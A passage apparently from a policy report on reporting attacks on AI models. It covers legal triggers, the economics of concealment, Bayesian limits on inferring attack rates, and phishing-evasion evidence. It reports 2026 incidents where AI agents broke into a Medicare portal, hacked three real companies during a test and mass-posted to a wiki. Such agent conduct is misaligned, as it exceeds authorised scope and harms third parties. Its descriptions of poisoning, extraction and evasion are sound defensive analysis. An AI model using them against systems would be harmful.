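| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | No listed harm | Disputed | Not a general-purpose model |
| Code of Practice | Probably a near miss, so no separate report | Yes, within 5 days | Not a general-purpose model |
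| GDPR | No personal data affected | Only if someone could get personal data out of the weights | Yes, for the altered records, unless the risk to patients is unlikely |
| EU medical device law | No | No | Yes, within 15 days |
| US securities rule | Probably not material | Probably, if the company is listed | Only if the manufacturer is listed in the US and the incident is material |
| California, SB 53 | No injury | No injury | Not a model of the required size |
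| New York and Illinois | No injury | No injury | Not a model of the required size |

The company with the backdoor probably doesn't have to tell anyone, even though other companies may have trained the same backdoor into their models from the same web pages and would need to know what to look for. The Code might require a report if the attacker had broken into the company's servers to plant the backdoor, since that could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but here the attacker only published web pages.

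The AI Office should hear about the copied weights within five days if the company has signed the Code. The public would hear only if the company is listed and judges the theft to be material. A private company that hasn't signed could keep the theft secret unless the Commission's reading of Article 55 prevails or the weights contain personal data. It could reason that copying a file doesn't damage property. A regulator might reply that a model loses much of its value when a competitor also has it, and the Act doesn't settle which is right.

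The hospital case produces the most reports, but none of them has to describe an attack on a model. EU medical device law requires the manufacturer to report a malfunction that seriously harmed a patient's health or might have done so. This is stricter than the AI Act, because the manufacturer would have to report a dangerous fault even if doctors had caught every missed tumour in time. The manufacturer can report the fault without knowing its cause. The data protection report, however, depends on someone discovering that the records had changed. If the engineers blame the fall in accuracy on a new type of scanner, the authorities will receive a report of a faulty device but won't be told about the tampering.

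### Should harm or compromise trigger the duty?

The main argument for requiring reports only after harm occurs is that regulators can't read a report of every successful attack. The Next Web reported that the unit enforcing the EU's rules for leading AI companies had 36 people when its powers began. If 20 companies each had to report 10 successful prompt injections a day, the unit would receive 73,000 reports a year, most of them about trivial incidents such as a chatbot saying something silly. Even if all 36 people worked only on these reports for 220 eight-hour days a year, they would have about 52 minutes for each one.

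Companies would also have to write all those reports, and a small one might spend more time on them than on repairing its models. Harm is also easier to establish than an attack. People usually agree on whether a patient died, whereas specialists with full records can disagree about whether an agent was attacked or just followed a bad instruction. A report on an unrepaired backdoor is also useful to criminals. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system.

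A harm trigger works poorly for attacks whose harm comes late or happens elsewhere. By the time a stolen model injures someone, the company may have deleted the logs that would show how the thief got in, and other companies with the same weakness will have gone without a warning. A harm trigger also covers only failed defenses, so a company that finds a backdoor in time does not have to report it, although its account of how it did so might be the most useful one. Pustozerova and colleagues note that near misses can be a valuable source of learning.

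In ordinary computer security, the victim of an attack is usually the system's operator, and the aim of a report is to help others fix the same weakness. A law that protects only outsiders will tend to overlook attacks that mainly harm the company itself, such as the theft of its model.

Existing law can require companies to report an incident before it causes harm. The GDPR requires them to report data breaches unless the breach poses little risk. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for hospitals, energy companies and other important sectors, covers incidents that have caused or are "capable of" causing severe disruption or considerable damage. Organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The hospital in the third case might also have to report under NIS2 if the poisoning affected its services badly enough.

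A compromise trigger could discourage a company from looking for backdoors, because it has to report only those it finds. An injured patient is much harder to overlook than a backdoor. The Code's standard of reasonable suspicion reduces this problem, because a company can't avoid the duty simply by leaving an investigation unfinished, but the standard doesn't help if the company never runs a scan.

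Much of the disagreement disappears if the compromise trigger is narrow. Suppose the 20 companies had to report only unauthorised access to weights and confirmed tampering with a released model, and that each had five such cases a year. The AI Office would receive 100 reports, and its 36 staff could spend a combined 79 working days on each. For these attacks, the argument about trivial reports is weak, and the case for early reporting seems stronger. Successful prompt injections may be frequent and mostly harmless, so it makes more sense to require a report only after harm or a leak of personal data. Neither trigger would cover slow extraction through ordinary accounts, since the attacker never accesses the weights and usually harms only the company.

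## Why organisations stay silent when reporting is optional

A company that finds an unused backdoor in its model, or works out that somebody has been extracting it, usually has no legal duty to tell anyone. Its managers may still decide to. To see what they are weighing, let *C* be the cost of disclosing an incident now. Let *D* be the cost if the company says nothing and the incident comes out later, which happens with probability *p*. Silence then costs *pD* on average, so a firm that minds only its own costs stays silent when

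*pD* < *C*, which is the same as *p* < *C*/*D*.

If disclosing an attack costs an organisation €10 million (*C*), and staying silent costs €30 million (*D*) if the attack is exposed and nothing otherwise, then silence costs less on average when the probability of exposure (*p*) is below one third. At a 20% chance of exposure, silence costs €6 million on average, compared with €10 million for disclosure.

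### What moves the terms

An attack can damage a company's reputation whether the company reports it or is caught hiding it. Customers may leave when they hear about the attack, and more may leave if they learn that the company hid it. A public report also alerts people to possible grounds for a lawsuit, while concealment can add the complaint that the company misled them.

Trade secrets mostly raise *C*. A useful account of an extraction campaign would include the signals that revealed it, and the next attacker would avoid them. Copycat attacks also raise *C*, and they are a bigger worry for models than for ordinary software. A software company can often repair a flaw within days and then publish it safely, but nobody knows how to repair a model's general weakness to evasion or prompt injection, so a published attack may keep working for months.

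*p* depends largely on how likely outsiders are to notice an attack. People outside a company can see that its factory has stopped, but only the company's own logs show that someone has copied its model weights. If *p* is 2%, disclosure is in the company's interest only when *D* is more than 50 times *C*.

The next table varies the starting case. All the amounts are invented.

| Situation | *C* | *D* | Silence pays while *p* is below |
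|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Nobody can fix the flaw soon, so publication invites copycats | 18 | 30 | 60% |
| The attack hurt nobody outside, so few people would mind the silence | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| A regulator fines companies for concealment | 10 | 60 | 17% |
| The company can report in confidence | 2 | 30 | 7% |

An incident can also become public through the people who know about it. If *n* people or organisations know and each independently has a probability *r* of revealing it, the probability that at least one does is *p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* = 5%, *p* is 30% for seven of them and 34% for eight, which is enough to favour disclosure in the starting case. This gives managers a reason to tell as few people as possible, even if that means keeping the incident from colleagues who could help to find the cause.

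Lawyers may also encourage silence. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often take charge after a breach to keep the findings out of court, and sometimes tell investigators not to write a report. Fear of disclosure can therefore weaken the steps that come before reporting, because a company that has written nothing down will learn less from the attack.

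The model leaves out that managers have to guess *p*, that somebody else may be in charge if the incident comes out years later, and that managers can put off the decision. Investigators may reasonably need a few days to rule out a false alarm, but managers can also use this as an excuse to wait several months.

### What share prices show

If the public punished breaches heavily, a company's share price should fall when it announces one. Economists test this with event studies, which compare the share price around the announcement with the price expected from the movement of the whole market.

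The falls in share price are mostly small. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found an average drop of about 0.6% on the day of the announcement, and within days the effect was no longer statistically significant. The size of the fall seems to depend more on what the intruders took than on the breach itself. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) found a drop of more than 5% when the breach exposed confidential data, but no significant reaction otherwise. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, in a 2018 working paper on successful cyberattacks, likewise found an effect on the target company only when the attackers had obtained consumers' financial information.

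So the studies support the fear of reputational damage when sensitive data leaks, but give it little support otherwise. Most attacks on models leak no customer data. On this evidence, a bank that admitted its fraud model had been fooled for a month would have little to fear from investors. But none of these studies covered attacks on models, and a company whose value depends entirely on one model might fare much worse if somebody stole the weights. Share prices also don't measure how disclosure affects privately held companies.

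Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) come closest to measuring *C* and *D* in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light. If we put these figures directly into the model, a company can expect to lose less by staying silent when *p* is below 0.7/3.6, or 19%.

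That threshold is probably too low. Amir and colleagues think that managers withhold the more severe attacks. If so, part of the 3.6% is a reaction to the attack itself and not to the silence. If a typical withheld attack would have cost 2.5% had the company announced it, staying silent would lose the company less on average up to a *p* of 69%. They also estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think it about 40% likely, as we would expect if companies disclose mainly when they think the news will get out anyway. The data also leave out the attacks that companies successfully kept secret.

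### OpenAI's intrusion of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The breach became public in July 2024, when Metz reported it in The New York Times (*A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*).

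According to Metz's sources, the executives stayed silent because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and because they saw no threat to national security. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Both reasons concern harm to other people, and they are reasonable in that respect. Notification laws also wouldn't usually have applied. But other AI companies, which keep similar secrets in similar chat systems, might have wanted to know how the hacker got in. The second reason also relied on attribution, which is often wrong, and a private individual can sell what they have stolen to a government.

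This secret stayed out of the press for about 15 months, longer than the formula above predicts for one shared with a whole company. Employees have jobs and shares to lose, so *r* may be far below 5%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who had warned the board about weak security, alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the article appeared.

The hacker used an ordinary intrusion to take descriptions of the technology, not weights or training data, so the case is not a confirmed attack on a model. But it shows that a leading AI company could recognise a theft of technical secrets, discuss it with all its staff and still keep it out of every public database for more than a year.

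### The delays of 2026

In three incidents in 2026, AI agents were the attackers rather than the targets, but the companies still had to decide whether and when to disclose them.

OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 19 June. An agent researching medical spending got the server to carry out its instructions and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

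| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the first person who dealt with it | 10 to 11 September | almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | from 10 September | 9 days |

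OpenAI may not have known about the breach for about two thirds of the 83 days before its email. It found the breach only when it went back over billions of agent runs. After that, it chose to wait four weeks, or at least failed to hurry, and sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Government staff then worried that the company might announce the breach before ministers were ready, so the recipient of a report can also have reasons to want a delay.

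This time, waiting had visible consequences. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained that OpenAI had taken too long. The government set up a taskforce, and according to Information Age, the affair strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Fischer and Presta note that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation.

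Google's case began in May, when its Gemini model broke into three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. The exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and the model had internet access by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. Irregular says it notified the AI companies concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It also said it had contacted the affected companies, so they may have known well before the public did.

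Google was never likely to keep this incident quiet. The tester knew about it, the three companies could have found traces in their own logs, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents from tests that Irregular ran. By then Google was one of the last large AI companies that hadn't disclosed an incident, so reporters had an obvious reason to ask whether it had had one too.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and the Journal, Google's stated reason for its silence was that it did not regard the episode as "model misalignment", meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The model had treated real companies as part of the exercise and stopped after detecting its error.

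OpenAI also said nothing at first about the third incident, in which its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports the company's explanation that it had treated this as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki posts for weeks and kept them hidden while it dealt with the aftermath of the break-in. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

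Google's explanation for not announcing its incident was that it was not misalignment, while OpenAI's was that its incident was misalignment. Either explanation may be sincere. But if each company decides which category an incident belongs to and what that category requires, it can put almost any incident in a category that doesn't require an announcement. Microsoft relied on its own classification in much the same way when it decided not to announce the Copilot logging flaw, which it had rated "important" and not "critical".

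A company can probably keep an attack on its own model secret for longer than any of these three incidents, in which outsiders had some evidence they could find and complain about. When someone poisons a company's training data or copies its weights, the company holds the evidence and would be embarrassed to reveal it.

### Which flaws AI companies want to hear about

Outsiders sometimes find a flaw before the company does. A company's disclosure policy sets out where they can report it, which flaws count and whether the company pays for reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. Ninety-six (36%) had no channel for reports, not even an email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their policies.

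The table counts the policies that explicitly accept or exclude each kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The vendors that name extraction and poisoning nearly always accept reports of them, and Piao and colleagues think this is because extraction threatens the vendor's intellectual property. But nine policies are a small share of 264 vendors, though the other vendors wouldn't necessarily turn a report away. The maker of the code editor Cursor has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI, and vendors may accept reports of many attacks under their general terms.

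Vendors gave several reasons for excluding flaws. Eight wanted proof of a real effect on security, and seven said the behaviour was expected from a language model. Five complained that researchers couldn't reproduce the problem reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said problems with a model's behaviour are not separate bugs that it can fix directly, and it sends such reports to another channel that pays nothing.

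These are sensible reasons for not paying a bounty. A company that paid for every jailbreak would soon run out of money without making its model much safer. But excluding a flaw also makes the public record worse, because whoever finds it has less reason to write it up carefully and may just post it on social media. Some vendors also ignore the reports they receive. Piao and colleagues recount how an earlier team told several companies that hidden characters could fool their language software. Few replied, and most left the flaw in place.

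All these policies concern flaws rather than attacks. If a researcher tells a vendor that its model can be extracted, the vendor may check its logs and find an extraction campaign, but a disclosure policy doesn't oblige it to report the campaign.

### Reasons to publish

Companies do publish some attacks voluntarily. The model can account for this if we add a gain *G* that the company gets from disclosure, which makes the net cost of disclosure *C* − *G*. When *G* exceeds *C*, the company will publish even if nobody would otherwise have found out about the attack.

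Organisations that report an attack voluntarily may gain credit for candour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, and Anthropic published a detailed account of its own agents' incidents. Both companies can now cite these documents when regulators ask whether they can be trusted. The smaller fall in share prices after voluntary disclosure fits this idea, although the attacks disclosed voluntarily may have been milder.

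Reporting an attack can also help a company to sell something or win an argument. Anthropic's reports on distillation named foreign rivals, supported its case for tighter controls on China and implied that its models were worth stealing. These benefits don't make the reports false, but they do suggest which attacks companies are more willing to publish. A company looks better reporting that a competitor needed 24,000 fake accounts to copy its model than reporting that a teenager fooled its fraud detector. The public record therefore probably overrepresents attacks that reflect well on the victim.

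Warning others is the best reason to publish an attack, but it is also the weakest incentive because the benefit goes to other organisations. Suppose a company loses 10 by disclosing an attack, and the warning saves five other companies 8 each. The six companies are better off by 30 in total, but the one that discloses bears the whole loss. Each company would therefore prefer that the other five report, and if all six reason this way, none of them will.

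### Confidential reporting

The obvious remedy is to reduce *C* by letting companies warn others without telling the world. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked possible improvements to AI security. They put trusted systems for sharing information and incidents second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the firm whose test led to Google's incidents.

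MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative is the most direct attempt so far to collect voluntary reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 11 other systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. MITRE's form was the longest, with 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory. It was also one of the nine that don't let the reporter stay anonymous, so a company has to trust MITRE to remove its name before sharing the report. There seems to be no public count of the reports MITRE has received, and the earlier AI Risk Database received very few.

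Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form with six required fields, which people could use to send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. They designed it with help from 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form would save researchers from writing the same report repeatedly. It would help less with a company that has been attacked, because the company already knows where to send a report but is deterred by the possible consequences.

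In its security standard for AI systems, EN 304 223, the European standards body ETSI asks developers to publish a disclosure policy and prepare a plan for incidents. If the 96 vendors without a reporting channel followed the standard, researchers would at least know where to send reports. But the standard is voluntary, and a company can meet both requirements without announcing an attack.

A safe harbour removes a legal risk for outsiders who test a model in good faith and report what they find, so it may lead them to report more flaws. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 67% of the policies that mention AI promise researchers a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. These promises don't protect the company itself from its customers' lawsuits.

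Legal protection has had mixed results in getting companies to share information about ordinary computer attacks. A US law of 2015 shielded companies from liability when they shared technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses of hostile servers, but gave them little incentive to do so. The Department of Homeland Security ran a free exchange for sharing these signs. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number shared through the exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important contributor had stopped sharing.

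Aviation is the usual model of successful voluntary reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA receives around 100,000 reports in a typical year, removes the names and publishes the accounts in a searchable database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that mature high-risk fields collect reports of near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

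Pilots report their mistakes partly because doing so can protect them from punishment. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots also send their reports to NASA rather than the regulator, so they don't have to confess to the body that could punish them.

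Copying aviation's reporting scheme for attacks on models would be harder. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, and readers could probably guess which company had lost a model's weights from the model's size and release date. A more basic problem is that immunity helps only people who would otherwise face a penalty. A company that hides an attack on its own model usually breaks no rule, so a regulator has no punishment to waive.

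Legislators could give companies a reason to report by fining them for concealing attacks. Suppose the fine raised *D*, the loss a company suffers if a concealed attack is exposed, from 30 to 60, and the company could avoid this loss by reporting in confidence at a cost of 2. Reporting would then cost less on average than silence whenever the chance of exposure was above about 3%. Other companies would receive the warning, though the public might not. But a company whose model weights were stolen by a careful thief might still estimate the chance of exposure at 1% and not report the theft.

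## Whether few reports mean few attacks

The higher the reporting probability, *q*, the more strongly a shortage of reports suggests that attacks are rare. *q* is the chance that an attack passes every step of the reporting chain and becomes public. If nearly every poisoning of a fraud model became public, a bank that had never heard of one could reasonably conclude that nobody does it. If almost none did, the bank would probably have heard nothing whether or not such attacks were happening.

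### When silence is evidence

Suppose we want to know whether anyone attacked a particular model last year, and we find no public report. Let *a* be the probability we gave to an attack before we looked. Without an attack, silence was certain (leaving aside false reports). With one, the chance of silence was 1 − *q*. Bayes' rule combines these into the probability of an attack given the silence:

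P(attack | silence) = *a*(1 − *q*) / (*a*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *a*).

The table starts from even odds, so *a* is 50%.

| Reporting probability *q* | Probability of an attack after finding no report |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.02 | 49% |

When *q* is small, an empty record barely changes people's beliefs, so those who disagreed at the start can still disagree after years without a report. At *q* = 0.02, someone who began at 90% moves to 89.8%, and someone who began at 10% moves to 9.8%.

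Silence therefore counts at least a little against an attack unless *q* is zero, so the popular slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is, strictly speaking, wrong. Philosophers of science measure the strength of such evidence with the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, by the ratio of the two probabilities. For silence the ratio is 1/(1 − *q*), which is 10 when *q* is 0.9 and 1.02 when *q* is 0.02. Biologists face the same problem with fossils. Failing to find a fossil halfway between two species counts only slightly against a common ancestor, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those.

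Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, objects that geologists and palaeontologists appeal to missing evidence even when they did not much expect to find any. Brewer thinks these appeals are justified because they help researchers investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the other assumptions on which the conclusion depends. The law of likelihood can handle these cases too, by giving the missing evidence a small weight. But Brewer's advice suits attacks on models well, where the assumptions to investigate are that companies kept the logs, that someone looked at them, and that anyone who found an attack would have told someone.

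### One public report for every 250 attacks

We can estimate *q* by multiplying the chances that an attack passes each step, given that it passed all the earlier ones. The chances below are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured them for attacks on models.

| Step | Chance of passing | Share of all attacks that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.5 | 50% |
| Flagged | 0.1 | 5% |
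| Recognised as an attack | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Disclosed | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Collected | 0.8 | 0.4% |

This gives *q* = 0.004, or one public report for every 250 attacks. Even if every step worked 90% of the time, 41% of attacks would go unreported. Flagging every recorded attack would raise *q* to 0.04, while perfect databases would raise it only to 0.005.

To go from one model to a whole industry, assume that attacks follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. If λ is the expected number of attacks in a year and each has the same independent chance *q* of becoming public, the expected number of reports is λ*q*, and

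P(no reports) = e^(−λ*q*).

With 100 expected attacks and *q* = 0.004, the probability of a year without a single report is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

| Expected attacks | *q* = 0.0004 | *q* = 0.004 | *q* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99% | 96% | 67% |
| 100 | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 2% | practically 0% |
| 10,000 | 2% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

A year with no public reports puts an upper limit on the expected number of attacks, λ. The chance of seeing no reports falls to 5% when λ*q*, the expected number of reports, is about 3. At *q* = 0.004, the upper limit with 95% confidence is therefore 3/0.004, or about 750 expected attacks. If every attack became public, the limit would be about 3.

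So a year without reports is strong evidence against a very large number of attacks, but it does little to distinguish between smaller numbers. With *q* at 0.004, such a year is 52 times as likely if we expect 10 attacks as if we expect 1,000, but only 1.4 times as likely if we expect 10 as if we expect 100.

Some attacks are reported, and even a few reports raise the estimate a lot. With five reports in a year and *q* = 0.004, the estimate would be about 1,250 attacks. Allowing a 5% chance of error at each end, the expected number could be between about 490 and 2,600.

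### Shared causes and an uncertain *q*

The formula assumes that attacks and reports are independent, but they probably are not, because attackers reuse tricks that work. Suppose they try each trick on ten companies, and it is noticed either at all ten or at none. The 100 expected attacks then form ten campaigns, each with a 0.4% chance of becoming public. The probability of a year without reports rises from 67% to 96%, and the upper limit rises from 750 attacks to about 7,500.

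One report can also prompt others. Suppose each of the ten companies has its own 0.4% chance of exposing the trick, and the first to do so prompts the other nine to check their logs and publish what they find. The probability of no reports stays at about 67%, but any reports now come ten at a time. A sudden increase in reports may therefore result from one discovery rather than an increase in attacks.

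The steps of the chain also share causes. If half of all companies keep good logs, and the same half have someone who looks for suspicious inputs, then half of all attacks pass both steps. Multiplying the two averages would give only a quarter. Estimates of *q* that multiply averages from separate surveys of logging and monitoring will therefore tend to be too low.

Uncertainty about *q* makes a much bigger difference. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.0076 or 0.0004. The average is still 0.004, but the chance of silence is now the average of two exponentials:

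P(no reports) = ½e^(−0.0076λ) + ½e^(−0.0004λ).

For 100 expected attacks this is 71%, hardly different from before. But the upper limit rises from 750 to nearly 5,800, because many attacks could go unreported if the lower value of *q* is the true one. In general, being unsure about *q* makes it more likely that there are no reports than if *q* were known to equal its average.

Suppose there is a 6% chance that *q* is zero for some kind of attack, perhaps because nobody has a way to notice it. The probability of having no reports is then at least 6%, however many attacks there are. Because this is above 5%, an empty record sets no upper limit on the number of attacks at the 95% level.

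### Claims that no record could refute

If people who believe in hidden attacks treat every year with few reports as a sign of how well attackers hide, no evidence could ever count against their belief. Herley (2016) shows in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that much of computer security has this problem. A prediction that something will happen can be proved right but never wrong unless it has a time limit. Herley had used a six-letter, lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess it one day.

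Defences therefore accumulate, because a new attack can be a reason to add one, but no observation can show that an existing defence was unnecessary. A company that has protected its models against evasion for ten years can't tell from the absence of successful attacks whether the protection worked or nobody tried.

Herley assumes throughout that we recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, and says that otherwise every claim about outcomes is unfalsifiable. The assumption is reasonable for a bank account, because the owner will eventually notice the missing money. It often fails for a copied model or an unused backdoor. Claims about the outcomes of attacks on models are therefore harder to falsify than claims about the passwords in Herley's examples.

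Claims about the frequency of attacks are easy to test if they specify a number and a period. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) quotes a 2020 Gartner prediction that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. If there were only a million cyberattacks in 2022, the prediction implies 300,000 attacks on models. Even if only 0.4% of those were publicly reported (*q* = 0.004), there would be 1,200 public reports. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports on AI failures of all kinds. They found two reports with the keyword "evasion" and six with "adversarial machine learning".

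A keyword search will miss some cases, but *q* would have to be about 150 times lower than our already low figure for 300,000 attacks to produce eight results. The shortage of reports is therefore strong evidence against a claim this large.

### The case that attacks are rare

A simple explanation for the small number of reports is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want than attacking a model. For example, a thief who can get a password by phoning an employee and asking for it does not need to know how neural networks work.

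Raff, Benaroch and Farris give several examples in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Researchers have shown that small changes to a cancer-free medical scan can make a model classify it as cancerous. But someone who can get into a hospital's computers and alter a scan unnoticed could change the written diagnosis much more easily. Criminals who want to get malware past a virus scanner can disguise its contents with an ordinary program called a "packer" instead of computing an adversarial example.

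The attacks that work best in the laboratory also require the most knowledge of the model. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with full knowledge of an image classifier fooled it every time, while those with realistic, incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. They think the likely reason people have observed so few attacks is that full knowledge is hard to get. An attacker usually has to break into the company to get it, and once inside can often do something more profitable than attacking the model.

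A deployed model is also only one part of a system. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity and the second for fake or stolen accounts. The third checks whether an account behaves like a spammer's, for example by posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content with the kind of model that researchers often attack. A spammer has to get past all four layers, and usually can't tell which one blocked an attempt. Many published attacks need thousands of quick queries, which the first layer would probably stop.

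In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winning team of two needed only 320 queries but spread the work over 42 days, and the fastest perfect score took one person 12 days. A phisher who can put up a hundred crude pages in that time may gain more by doing that.

Raff and colleagues rate attacks in a grid, by type and by how much the attacker knows. They rate evasion with limited knowledge as realistic and model theft with limited knowledge as possible but preventable. They give poisoning a probability of about zero at every level of knowledge. When they looked for real examples of poisoning by outsiders for their case studies, they found none, though they excluded the chatbot Tay because people had manipulated it by hand.

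The best argument that few reports mean few attacks is that people tend to notice missing money. If an attack is profitable, somebody loses what the attacker gains. Attacks can also be discovered when the victim doesn't notice a loss, because extortionists have to contact the people they extort, gangs sell their tools to other gangs, and the police arrest accomplices who talk.

A technique used in many attacks should also be more likely to become public than any single attack. Suppose criminals had a reliable way to fool fraud models and used it on 100 banks. If each bank independently had a 2% chance of making the method public, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. By this argument, we might well miss most individual attacks, but we should have heard of any profitable method in wide use.

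### What the argument leaves out

Apruzzese and colleagues' best-known evidence is about phishing pages, and it supports a narrower conclusion than their paper's title might suggest. A security company gave them access to the logs of a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often, it gave inconclusive results on 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

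The phishers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On other pages, they left out the name or the logo, or misspelled words such as "password". None of these tricks requires calculating how a neural network will respond, and criminals have used some of them for decades.

Blurring a logo so that a classifier fails to recognise it is evasion, even if the attacker knows no mathematics. If the other half of the uncertain pages was similar, one company met about 200 such pages in a month, counting only those that imitated the 40 most popular targets, whereas the researchers' keyword searches of the AI Incident Database found eight results for all companies and all years. When somebody looked for evasion in the logs, they found plenty. This crude kind is common, but almost nobody reports it, presumably because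 a security company sees it as just another phishing page.

The sample also can't show how common sophisticated attacks are. The detector sent analysts only the pages it was uncertain about. It would have confidently classified a perfect adversarial example as harmless, so no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be sure how the phishers made even the 100 pages they examined, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the phishers.

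The argument from money also has a weakness. A bank will notice that it has lost money, but it loses money to fraud every day, and it will record the theft as ordinary fraud if nobody recognises that the model was the weak point. The estimate of 87% assumes that the 100 banks are independent, which is unlikely if they all use similar monitoring and all lack people who understand attacks on models. If there is a 70% chance that none of them could recognise the method, the probability of hearing about it falls to 26%.

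Some attackers take a copy of the model rather than money. The distillation campaigns of 2026 suggest that several companies found copying a language model well worth the effort. Raff and colleagues doubted that model theft was worth the trouble, because a competitor could build its own model and a copy would always lag behind the original. They calculated that copying a translation service with over 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, once for each pair of languages. Their argument was reasonable for translation, but a general model answers questions on every subject through one interface, so the copier doesn't have to start again for each skill.

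Raff and colleagues' low estimate for poisoning rests partly on the belief that an attacker would need to change a lot of data. The experiments in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor make this less convincing, at least for simple backdoors. Raff and colleagues also say they filled in the grid using their own judgement. They found no real cases of poisoning, but this adds little support because poisoning is one of the attacks that companies are least likely to recognise.

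They also don't expect the situation to last. They write that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies improve their ordinary security. They think governments, banks and companies that supply models to others are already at special risk. Even if we could establish that attacks were rare in the past, we could not safely assume that these organisations will face few in the future.

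A company that believes attacks are rare has little reason to spend money looking for them. It will then find few, even if they are common, and take this as confirmation that they are rare.

### How visible each kind of attack is

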